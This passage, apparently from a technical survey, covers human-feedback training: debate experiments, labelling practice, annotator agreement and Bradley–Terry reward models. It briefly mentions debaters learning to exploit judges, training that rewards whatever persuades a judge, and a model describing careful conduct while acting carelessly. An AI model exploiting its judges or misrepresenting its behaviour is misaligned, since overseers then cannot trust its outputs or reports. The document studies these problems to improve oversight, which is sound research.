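A fluent explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* with 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether a claim was true, exchanged messages with an AI adviser that argued for an assigned side, and judged again. In the 140 sessions where the participant began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, the participant ended with the right answer only 49.3% of the time. Correct advisers were more persuasive, winning over 74.7% of participants who had started out wrong, but that does little to protect someone who cannot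 tell whether their adviser is right. Training on human approval can make the problem worse by rewarding whatever convinces the judge.

Debate is meant as a remedy, and the same study found that it helped. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% when two advisers argued opposite sides, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser, who was right about half the time. People with mainstream views and people with sceptical views each gained about seven percentage points from debate. All the advisers had relevant sources to cite.

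Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger study with 507 people on scientific and technical subjects that few people know well. They arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false general belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser again brought no improvement. The gain is large partly because initial accuracy was below the 50% expected from random guessing.

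Irving and colleagues worried that people would believe whatever they wanted to hear, and suggested a majority vote of several judges as one safeguard. The 2026 results support this. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' answers after a debate and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy reached 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the question among themselves did not significantly improve accuracy.

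Other kinds of help have done less well. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to AI oversight. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from a model, each with a short rationale. In another, the model divided the task into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. This resembles amplification, except that in amplification the person divides the task. The table shows these results beside those of the debate studies. For Shi and colleagues, it compares the majority answers of three raters with and without help.

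| Study | Form of help | Correct without help | Correct with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Shi and colleagues | Candidate answers with rationales | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Shi and colleagues | Task divided into parts | 62.5% | 64.5% |

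The averages from Shi and colleagues hide a worrying pattern: raters with help did better on questions the model got right but worse on those it got wrong, the opposite of what a supervisor needs. On the questions the model got wrong, raters without help were right about 36% of the time, compared with 20.6% for those given candidate answers and 21.8% for those given divided tasks. On one dataset, the model had already filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly reviewed its work. The study did not establish that the help caused these differences, but they are large and similar for both methods.

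The evidence on debate is limited too. Carro and colleagues describe the earlier experiments as mixed. Debate helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, but without such an advantage it did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. Their own results for AI judges, which would be much cheaper than people, varied by model. With debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

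Most of these studies test only whether debate helps a judge. The original proposal also requires that training on the judge's decisions make the systems more honest. Carro and colleagues cite a first result from 2026 in which debate training reduced the exploitation of flaws in the reward, and another in which debaters learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that the safety case for debate requires a trustworthy reward and also depends on assumptions about how training converges, how widely the systems explore, and whether they can hide flaws in arguments too complicated to check.

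### From judging text to judging action

People's approval of what a system writes is poor evidence of how it will act. A model could learn to describe careful behaviour well and then behave carelessly when it controls a robot or a bank account. The 2019 tasks avoided this problem because the summary or continuation was the whole action, and the labeller saw all of it.

Some actions on a computer are also text, such as an email or a command, and people can judge these directly. But a command that looks harmless may have effects that appear only later or elsewhere. Irving and colleagues proposed holding a separate debate about each action a system takes. Leike and colleagues suggested splitting a system into one part that writes a readable plan and another that carries it out, so that a person can approve the plan first.

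In a study by Shi and colleagues, raters without AI help correctly judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans for an AI agent. Accuracy on these plans fell to 81.2% when raters had candidate answers and 84.9% when the task was divided, while accuracy on safe plans rose. This is some evidence that people can recognise most dangerous plans of this kind when they read them, though AI help seems to make them more lenient. Finding out whether a system then follows the plan it has shown requires watching what it does.

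### Working without the true score

Moving from the simulator to text also meant losing the hidden score that had exposed so many errors in the Atari experiments, but researchers can recover part of what it provided. Ziegler and colleagues used their Amazon review classifier as a synthetic judge, and found that 20,000 to 60,000 of its answers were enough to train a model nearly as well as using the classifier's score directly. Irving and colleagues proposed giving the debaters information that the judge lacks, so that experimenters who know the right answer can test whether weaker judges reach it. The studies of 2025 and 2026 likewise used questions with known answers. These methods can find faults in the training process or in people's judgement, but only for properties that can already be scored and questions whose answers are already known.

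The simulator's score was an incomplete guide to safety. Leike and colleagues observe that nothing unacceptable can happen in a simulation, because the experimenter can always restart it. But a personal assistant could send an email it should never have written.

Ziegler and colleagues evaluated their summaries mainly by having them rated by labellers from the company that had supplied the training data, using the same instructions. They called this practice "perilous". A high rating would show that the model had learned to satisfy those labellers, and training created an incentive to exploit their habits. The group therefore included sample summaries in the paper so that readers could judge for themselves.

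## Asking people to compare texts

A reward model learns what people want only from their answers to comparison questions, so a confusing question or a careless answer affects everything trained on those answers. Ziegler and colleagues believed that the quality of their labels had limited their results. The following year, another OpenAI team with several of the same people redesigned the task and supervised the labellers much more closely, as described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020).

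### One labelling task

In the 2019 summarization task, a labeller sees a Reddit post and four machine-written summaries and picks the best summary. The instructions are only a few lines long. They rule out information that is not in the post and say that a good summary is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own. The record contains the post, the summaries and the number of the chosen one, without reasons for the choice or a ranking of the other three.

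Ziegler and colleagues also gave Scale AI, which supplied the labellers, about 100 comparisons they had made themselves as examples for the labellers to learn from. The style tasks had narrower instructions. For sentiment, labellers considered the moods of the characters and the narrator and the mood implied by events, and treated sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative. For description, they counted only physical details.

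Stiennon and colleagues showed labellers two summaries at a time. The labeller first read each summary without the post and wrote down what it seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story might miss. The labeller then rated, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better. The instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of weight: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. They also included a warning that there were no firm rules for trading one quality against another.

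A comparison the group drew at random shows why. The post is by a veterinary assistant whose dogs have fleas that resist the usual treatments. Only a product called Comfortis has worked, and the writer wants to know whether it can seriously harm a dog. One summary wrongly lists Comfortis among the products that fleas resist, but it mentions that the writer doesn't want to harm the dogs. The other wrongly says that nothing has worked and omits the worry about harm, but it asks for information about Comfortis, as the post does. The labeller has to decide which faults matter more.

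### Two candidates or four

Much of the work in judging a summary is reading the original. Suppose a labeller reads 250 words a minute. A 500-token post has about 375 words and takes 90 seconds to read, and a 75-token summary takes about 13 seconds. Choosing the better of two summaries takes just under two minutes of reading and produces one result. Choosing the best of four takes about 2 minutes 24 seconds of reading but produces three results, because the winner beat each of the others. Reading time per result falls from 117 seconds to 48.

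Choosing the best of four texts gives three pairwise results, but these give less information than three separate comparisons because they all involve the same winner. The choice is also harder, because the labeller has to weigh the faults of four texts at once. Ziegler and colleagues found this hard to do consistently even when they labelled the samples themselves.

### Comparisons or ratings

Labellers could instead score each text. Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons for their video clips because people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them. They also tested the two formats without people, by training reward models either on synthetic comparisons or on each clip's true total reward. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, where the size of the reward varies widely. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than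 its sign, neither format was consistently better.

Ziegler and colleagues began with ratings from 1 to 10, which can carry more information per label than comparisons, but ran into several problems. Two good labellers often used the scale differently, so the researchers had to adjust their scores before combining them. When most scores were 7 or 8, a careless labeller could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy such as always answering in that range. The scores also drifted during training, because labellers adjusted their standards as the text generator changed. The researchers switched to comparisons, which were almost as useful as scores in tests with synthetic labels.

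The main evidence for ratings comes from machine translation, although the first result was negative. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues analysed 148,000 star ratings that eBay users had given to Spanish translations of 69,412 product titles. Half of the titles had five stars. Three bilingual experts re-rated 1,000 of the translations, and their average ratings did not correlate with the users' (−0.05). For example, users gave the translated name of a packet of bean seeds one star, while the experts gave it 4.66. The users may have been rating the product, its picture or the purchase in general. Training on the stars did not significantly improve the translations, but data on which translated titles people clicked in search results did help.

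The experts barely agreed with one another either, so careless shoppers were not the only problem. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) tested whether ratings collected under better conditions would be more useful. The study used 400 pairs of English translations of sentences from German TED talks. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and 14 others compared them in pairs, with the option of stating no preference. Each group judged some items twice.

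The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. As with Fleiss' kappa, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Answers included | Alpha for ratings | Alpha for pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.231 | 0.239 |
| All, adjusted for each rater's use of the scale | 0.282 | not possible |
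| Only the raters most consistent with themselves | 0.506 | 0.391 |
| Only the less disputed items | 0.324 | 0.352 |

The adjustment subtracts each rater's average mark and divides by the spread of their marks, so that a harsh rater's 3 can count the same as a generous rater's 4. The last two rows for ratings include this step. It doesn't apply to comparisons, because raters choose between two texts instead of marking them on a scale.

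*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) cites the figures of 0.51 and 0.39 as proof that pairs have no advantage for translation, and objects to "blanket statements" in favour of pairs. The data support a weaker conclusion, because the filter left only eight raters in one group and five in the other, and removing disputed items instead of raters put pairs slightly ahead. Students who compared pairs were also more consistent with their own earlier answers (0.51 against 0.40), though this difference could be due to chance, and they found their task slightly easier. With all answers included and no adjustment, the formats were about equally reliable.

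Ratings did have an advantage in training. The researchers fitted one reward model to the ratings and another to the pairs, then measured how well each model's scores correlated with the number of edits new translations needed to match a human reference. The correlation was 0.22 for ratings and 0.13 for pairs, both weak. With error-free synthetic feedback, the figures were 0.26 and 0.13, so human inconsistency cannot explain why the pairs did worse. One likely reason is that 800 ratings give more information than 400 choices about the overall quality of each translation. A rater can give two poor translations low ratings, but a choice between them does not show that both are poor.

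Reinforcement learning raised the translation system's BLEU score from 27.0 to 28.1 when the reward model learned from ratings, and to 27.8 when it learned from pairs. The result from ratings is encouraging, since training directly on the same 800 rated translations without a reward model reached only 27.5. However, both reward models also trained on 90,000 other translations that a program had scored against references.

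A difference in setup helps explain the apparent contradiction between the two lines of work. The students judged a fixed set of translations, so a rater's average mark mostly reflected how strict the rater was. In the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the samples changed during training. A rise in a labeller's average could mean that the summaries had improved or that the labeller had become more generous, and adjusting for that average would remove both effects. Ratings are therefore a reasonable choice when reliable raters judge a fixed collection of texts, but they are much harder to use during a long training run.

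*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) had people rate single chatbot answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, compare the same answers in pairs. After the ratings were converted into preferences, the two formats gave different results for about 60% of 500 pairs. Most of these were a tie in one format and a preference in the other, and the formats favoured opposite answers in only 14% of all pairs. When comparing individual people, the paper counted a tie against a preference as half agreement. By that rule, the two formats would agree 63% of the time, and one person's comparison agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time. Switching formats may therefore add little to the disagreement that already exists between people about answers of similar quality.

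The choice between ratings and comparisons still affected the evaluation of trained systems. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings by GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with those of a reference system, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5 for the one trained on ratings. A test in only one format can exaggerate the benefit of training in that format.

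The choice between comparing and scoring also matters for AI judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that assertive, wordy or flattering text misled AI judges more often when they compared two responses than when they scored each separately, even though the prompt told them to assess only whether the response followed instructions.

### How much better?

A plain choice also doesn't show how much better one text is. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare two models. One corrects a dangerous medical error in its answer to one prompt, and the other improves the style of its answers to two prompts. Counting wins favours the second model, though most people would rather have the first. They prove that no training method relying only on such choices can always find the most preferred model, because people with different views about which improvements matter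 most can make the same choices.

Their remedy is to ask labellers how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Five labellers did this for over 25,000 pairs, and the extra question made each label take roughly 6 to 10% longer. In one pair with a high value, 6.34, the worse response to a question about data structures was just "#NAME?". In a pair with a value of 0.13, both responses explained the term "nuclear family", but one was more formal and informative.

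A model trained on these amounts predicted them for pairs kept out of training with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain choices, so the amounts contain information that the choices lack. They may still not measure importance correctly, because the predictions were tested only against the labellers' own stated amounts, and no money changed hands. The nine-point scale that Stiennon and colleagues used doesn't solve this problem either, since it measures certainty, and a person can be completely certain about a trivial improvement.

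### How often labellers agree

Ziegler and colleagues had five labellers answer 5% of the questions to measure agreement. They later took 100 of these questions from each of two tasks and had two authors answer each one. The table gives the chance that two people chose the same text out of four. The margin of error is about two percentage points for pairs of labellers and five for the other pairs.

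| Who made the two choices | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two random choosers | 25% | 25% |
| Two labellers | 38% | 46% |
| An author and a labeller | 44% | 38% |
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text instead describes the 38% and 46% as agreement between authors and labellers. The appendix is probably right, because it lists every combination separately, with margins of error. Either way, the labels were informative but much less consistent than the authors' own.

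If the appendix is right, labellers agreed with each other on Reddit summaries somewhat more than they agreed with the authors. The eight-point gap is larger than either margin of error. A habit that the labellers shared but the authors did not could produce such a gap, and the authors later suspected that some labellers were checking mainly for copied text.

Scale's quality control would have had difficulty detecting such a habit. A few trusted labellers first answered many questions, and the company kept the questions on which several of them agreed. It mixed these benchmark questions with the real ones and removed freelancers who did badly on them. This catches people who answer at random, but if the trusted labellers share a bad habit, freelancers with the same habit will score better on the benchmark. Questions on which the labellers agree are also likely to be easier than average. *Users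 as Annotators* (2025), which proposes collecting preferences from ordinary chatbot users, notes that preference questions often have no correct answer, which limits the value of the usual tests with known answers.

The benchmark questions also used samples from the original language model, so labellers could tell them apart from the real questions as the text generator changed. Because training needed labels quickly, some poor ones had already been used by the time Scale identified the person responsible. Quality control also added to the cost. The paper's label counts leave out benchmark answers and work by rejected labellers, which for a short training run could easily outnumber the labels used.

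Careful people also change their own answers when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and preferred the same response only 68% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Because one person's answers can change within days, checking can't make two people agree perfectly on these questions.

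### Closer work with labellers

Stiennon and colleagues defined the task as producing the best possible summaries by the researchers' own judgement, and organised the labelling around that standard. They compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few labellers before writing the full instructions. New labellers went through paid training, in which they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who reached a minimum speed and level of agreement stayed.

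The researchers sent out comparisons in large batches, which left time to check the answers. Labellers could ask questions in a shared chat room, at office hours or in video calls. Between 10 and 20% of each labeller's comparisons came from a common pool, and the researchers used the disagreements as feedback. They paid labellers by the hour, which removed one reason to rush. They also dismissed the weakest performers.

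The researchers also checked whether the labellers' standards changed over time. Most batches included some comparisons between human-written reference summaries and samples from the same supervised model. Because these texts always came from the same two sources, a growing preference for one would probably mean that the labellers' criteria had shifted. The preference stayed roughly constant.

Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on comparisons between samples from one supervised model, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Across the whole training set, the estimated agreement between labellers and researchers was 73%. It ranged from about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest. Researchers agreed about 95% of the time after discussing a comparison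 with each other, so many of their disagreements came from one of them overlooking something or weighing it differently.

This 77% can't be compared directly with the 38% or 46% of the earlier project, which gave people four options instead of two. Two people choosing at random agree a quarter of the time with four options and half the time with two. A rough correction is to subtract chance agreement from the observed agreement and divide by the largest difference possible. For two authors judging Reddit summaries in 2019, this gives (61 − 25) / 75, or 0.48, and for two researchers in 2020 it gives (73 − 50) / 50, or 0.46, so agreement between researchers hardly changed. Between a labeller and a researcher, the corrected figure rose from 0.17, or 0.28 if the main text of the 2019 paper is right, to 0.54.

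Even the corrected figures are only a rough guide, because the summaries differed and the 2020 rates exclude cases where either person expressed indifference. The improvement is still large enough to suggest the new procedure worked. Because the group made many changes at once, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the training, the contact with researchers, the pay or the slower schedule.

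Discarding data to raise agreement is not always worthwhile. Stiennon and colleagues found that removing answers labellers had marked as uncertain made the reward model less accurate. Removing labellers who agreed less with the researchers did not help either. In the translation experiment, the strict selection of raters that raised alpha to 0.506 left the final BLEU score at 28.1. Noisy labels can still be useful for training, but they are poorly suited to testing. Stiennon and colleagues therefore kept only high-confidence answers in the data they used to choose between reward models, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* likewise tests models only on comparisons where the person called one response much better.

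### Combining several answers

Another way to improve labels is to ask several people and take the majority. Suppose three labellers judge a pair of summaries independently and each has a 70% chance of being right. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With enough such labellers, the majority would almost always be right.

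This depends on the labellers making separate mistakes. Suppose instead that on one comparison in five, everyone is misled by the same fluent but false sentence, and that on the others each person is right 87.5% of the time. Each labeller is still right 70% of the time overall. A majority of three is right 76.6% of the time, which looks almost as good, but adding more labellers can't raise it above 80%. The shared mistake would also appear in the reward model's training data as a consistent preference.

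Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common answer of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the labellers' errors were independent and the researchers were always right, agreement would have risen to about 81%. Errors the labellers shared or mistakes by the researchers could explain the smaller gain. Three answers also cost three times as much as one. The group usually collected one answer per comparison and had the labellers make more comparisons instead.

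High agreement between AI judges needs the same caution, because models trained on similar data may share the same biases and agree even when they are wrong. *TaP* (2025) reports that AI judges agreed with each other over 90% of the time, while human annotators agreed nearly 80% of the time (60 to 75% is more usual). The AI judges' preferences also matched people's in about 80 to 90% of cases, which is stronger evidence that the judges are right.

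People and AI systems can also divide the work. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), AI labelling guided by human judgements achieved higher agreement than either people or AI systems working alone.

### Asking a clearer question

Some disagreement comes from asking which summary is best. People may agree that one is more accurate and another more complete, and still choose differently. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labellers to describe what is wrong with a summary or to propose a correction. Two people might name different problems in the flea summaries, but each would probably accept that the other had found a real one. Answers of this kind would also make careless work easier to spot.

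Another option is to give annotators a written criterion for each comparison, as the benchmark *Omni-Reward* (2025) does for text and other media. Its annotators, a small group of PhD students, reached an alpha of 0.701, far above the figures in the translation study. But the researchers had to discard 23% of the samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators could not agree. Discarding disputed items tends to raise agreement on the rest, and it removes the cases where guidance would most help a reward model.

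Unstated criteria can also mislead the reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that reward models trained on a mix of pairs reflecting opposite preferences tended to pick up irrelevant features such as text formatting. Writing down the intended preference for each pair improved the AI-generated labels and helped avoid such conflicts.

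## Fitting a reward model to the comparisons

Labellers record choices, but the reward model outputs scores, so experimenters need a formula that turns scores into a predicted choice. They also need a loss, a number that measures how far the prediction was from the labeller's choice. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss.

### From scores to a loss

Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a labeller chooses A is

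P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by exp(r(A)) gives the second, which depends only on the difference between the scores. For scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1 and the probability is 0.731. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.953. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. A difference of 1 on the reward model's scale corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

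A good reward model makes the recorded choices probable. The probability of a whole set of choices is a product, which a logarithm turns into a sum, and a minus sign makes it a quantity to minimise. The loss for one comparison is therefore

loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected)

If the labeller chose the response with the score of 1.2, the loss is −ln 0.731, or 0.313. If the labeller chose the other one, it is −ln 0.269, or 1.313. A reward model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of 0.693 on every pair.

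Each training step raises the chosen response's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the model had given to the opposite choice. In this example, that probability is 0.269 if the labeller agrees with the model and 0.731 if the labeller disagrees. The model therefore changes little on pairs it already predicts confidently and correctly.

Stiennon and colleagues used this pairwise loss. Ziegler and colleagues had labellers choose from four responses, so they used the natural extension to four scores:

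loss = −ln [exp(r(chosen)) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄))]

With scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the four exponentials are 2.718, 1.649, 1 and 0.607, which add up to 5.974. The first response has a probability of 2.718 / 5.974, or 0.455, and the loss is 0.787 if the labeller chooses it. The formula in the 2019 paper lacks the minus sign. Minimising it as printed would make the labellers' choices less probable, so the omission is clearly a misprint.

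The four-way loss differs from the sum of the winner's three pairwise losses, which would be 0.989 here. A choice from four always produces a winner, but three separate comparisons can end without any response beating all the others.

Labellers sometimes click the wrong button, and with the plain loss a single mistake can have too much influence. If one response scores 10 points more than the other and a labeller picks the worse one by mistake, the loss is about 10, and the mistake influences the scores almost as much as any single comparison can. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. The same mistake then has a loss of about 3 and almost no influence on the scores. The losses in the two text projects don't include this allowance.

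### What the comparisons leave open

Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves all the predictions unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the scores. The amount added can even differ from prompt to prompt, because labellers never compare responses to different prompts. So if summaries of two different posts score 2 and 1, the first summary is not necessarily better.

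The level and spread of the scores matter once they are used as a reward. Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times during a run with continuous labelling, and each version could have produced scores with a different level and spread. The text generator's reward also included the KL penalty and a fixed score of −1 for summaries without a line break in the required place, and a change in the reward model's scale would have changed how much these counted. They therefore rescaled the scores so that responses from the reference model had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Christiano and colleagues did much the same for their agents.

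Stiennon and colleagues only shifted the scores, so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Shifting preserves the difference between two scores, which gives the predicted odds that a person would prefer one summary to the other. The reference summaries they had filtered out of their dataset scored on average more than 0.5 lower than those they kept, and a gap of 0.5 means odds of about 1.6 to 1 against the lower-scoring summary. Ziegler and colleagues also divided the scores by their spread, so the differences no longer give the odds directly.

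### The network

A reward model for text has to understand English, and 60,000 choices are far too few to learn it from, so Ziegler and colleagues started from their language model, GPT-2. At the end of a text, GPT-2's last internal layer holds 1,280 numbers that summarise the text. They replaced the layer that turns these numbers into logits with a new linear layer, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The new weights start at random values, and training on the comparisons adjusts them along with the rest of the network.

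The group went through the labels only once to avoid overfitting, where a network memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. Stiennon and colleagues also made a single pass, but they started from a model that had already learned to write summaries through supervised fine-tuning. They trained three to ten versions with different random starts and kept the one that did best on separate data, because the starting weights and the order of the examples affected the result.

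The text generator and the reward model begin as copies of the same network, and Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to keep them as one network with two outputs. This would have saved computation, and they hoped that what the network learned from generating text would also improve its reward estimates and make them harder to exploit. The attempts failed because the generator trains on at least 33 episodes for every label. Keeping the reward output accurate while so much other training changed the shared network would have meant repeating the labels many times and overfitting to them.

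### One score for a whole text

Christiano and colleagues applied the same formula to video clips, but their reward model scored every timestep and added up the scores for each clip. A labeller's choice therefore indicates which of two totals should be larger, and the network has to learn from many comparisons which moments mattered. A total of 1.2 over 24 steps could come from one step worth 1.2 or from 24 steps worth 0.05 each. But the agent receives a reward at every step, so it gets earlier feedback on what it did well.

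A sum ignores the order of events, which is acceptable for a robot that should keep moving forward. In text, the order of sentences can change the meaning, and the last sentence can contradict the first. Reward models for text score the complete response with one number, which can reflect these relations, but a low score does not identify the sentence at fault.

### What the reward model of 2020 had learned

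Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on new pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, labelling eight times as many comparisons, from 8,000 to 64,000, adds only about 3.3 points. The 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained on all the data, came close to the accuracy of a single person.

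The reward model also worked on news summaries, although its training data included no comparisons of them. It agreed with labellers on 66.5% of pairs, while labellers agreed with each other on 66.9%. A smaller model with 1.3 billion parameters reached 62.4%. Many pairs were hard to judge, so matching another labeller is a respectable result, but these figures don't show whether the model and the labellers were wrong about the same summaries.

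Accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't show which features of a summary affect the score, so the group built pairs that differed in one known way. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person did what the post described, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the original higher about 97% of the time. Such a swap would hardly change the ROUGE-1 score.

The group also asked labellers to improve summaries with the smallest possible edits, and had other people judge the results without knowing which version had been edited. The table gives the share of pairs in which the edited summary won.

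| Effect of the edit | Reward model, 1.3 billion | Reward model, 6.7 billion | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the summary shorter | 63.6% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| Made the summary longer | 86.8% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| All edits | 81.2% | 83.7% | 85.6% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, and the main text gives slightly lower ones, such as 62.6% for the larger model on edits that shortened the summary. Either way, the reward models were biased towards length, since they nearly matched people when an improvement added words but did much worse than people when it removed them. This gap is less visible in the overall averages because roughly three quarters of the edits made the summary longer.

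The reward model could distinguish between summaries that differed by a single word, but not reliably. Correcting "loved" to "liked" in a summary about a failed romance raised the score by 0.82, which corresponds to a predicted 69% chance that the corrected version would be preferred. In a summary of another post, about a friend who had smashed the writer's phone, a labeller corrected "lost a good friend" to "lost a good phone", but the score fell by 0.64.

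Some artificial summaries exposed cruder errors. When the researchers added "What should I do?" to a summary, the smaller model scored it higher about two thirds of the time, even though the posts came from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't ask for advice. Nearly two thirds of the dataset consists of posts about relationships, so the training data probably included many good summaries that ended with such a question. The larger model was more accurate on average and mostly avoided this mistake, but did worse on another test. It scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the smaller model.

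One way to address biases of this kind is to give the model the suspected features directly. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models to predict people's choices between chatbot answers in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. All ten scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, a measure of how well a model separates chosen from rejected answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding each answer's length, toxicity and similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal, raised the best score to 0.84. However, a model that receives the length directly may also reproduce labellers' preference for long answers more closely.

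### When no set of scores fits

The Bradley–Terry model makes the strong assumption that differences in preference add up. If people choose A over B 73.1% of the time and B over C 73.1% of the time, each score difference is 1, so A must score 2 higher than C and be chosen over it 88.1% of the time. Real choices may not follow this pattern. They can even be circular, with most people choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, which no three scores can reproduce.

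Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between people's actual choice probabilities and the predicted ones. The average weights each pair by how often people compared it. When some set of scores fits the choice probabilities exactly, training with enough data finds it. Otherwise, training finds the closest fit, which depends on which pairs the experimenters asked about.

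Suppose that each majority in the circle is 60%. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. If their preferences stay the same but they compare A with B four times as often as either other pair, the best scores are about 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B. The reward model then ranks A above C and C above B, although most people prefer C to A and B to C.

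More data does not remove this kind of error. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues trained one reward model on choices that fitted the assumption and another on choices that broke it. The best-fitting scores were the same in both cases, and both models had come close to them after 131,072 comparisons. The average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the model trained on choices that fitted the assumption and 6.6 for the other.

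The paper also gives a condition under which the assumption holds. If the preferred and rejected responses to each prompt come from two independent sources, some set of scores fits perfectly. Each response's score is the logarithm of its frequency among the winners divided by its frequency among the losers. A response that makes up 20% of the winners and 10% of the losers would score ln 2, or 0.69. Datasets in which someone creates the better response by editing the worse one strongly violate this condition, because the two responses depend on each other. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so such a dataset may still be suitable, but it needs checking.

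Even when the assumption holds, a reward model learns the scores much faster from some datasets than from others. Pukdee and colleagues identify two reasons. The **margin** is the difference between the true scores of two responses. When it is large, a moderate error will not reverse their order. **Connectivity** measures how well the compared pairs determine the scores of the test responses, which are the ones to be ranked later. If labellers compare three summaries only with each other and three others only with each other, their answers cannot be used to tell whether the first group is better than the second. Formally, connectivity is low when two possible reward models can give nearly the same score differences on all the compared pairs and still disagree widely on the test responses.

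The group proved a lower bound on accuracy that combines the two. For any margin k, accuracy is at least the share of test pairs with a margin of k or more, minus an error term that shrinks as connectivity, k and the number of comparisons grow. They then measured both quantities on four public datasets. For each dataset, they used 10,000 pairs to train a linear layer on the fixed internal representations of Llama 3.1 8B, and tested it on answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions.

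| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins, but its pairs connect much better to the test data than those of the two datasets that emphasise safety, and it produced a better reward model than either. This fits the theory, but four datasets are few. PKU-SafeRLHF did no worse than HH-RLHF despite much lower connectivity, and training on UltraFeedback would be expected to work best on UltraFeedback anyway. The test labels came from another reward model, so the last column measures agreement with that model.

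### Pooling people who disagree

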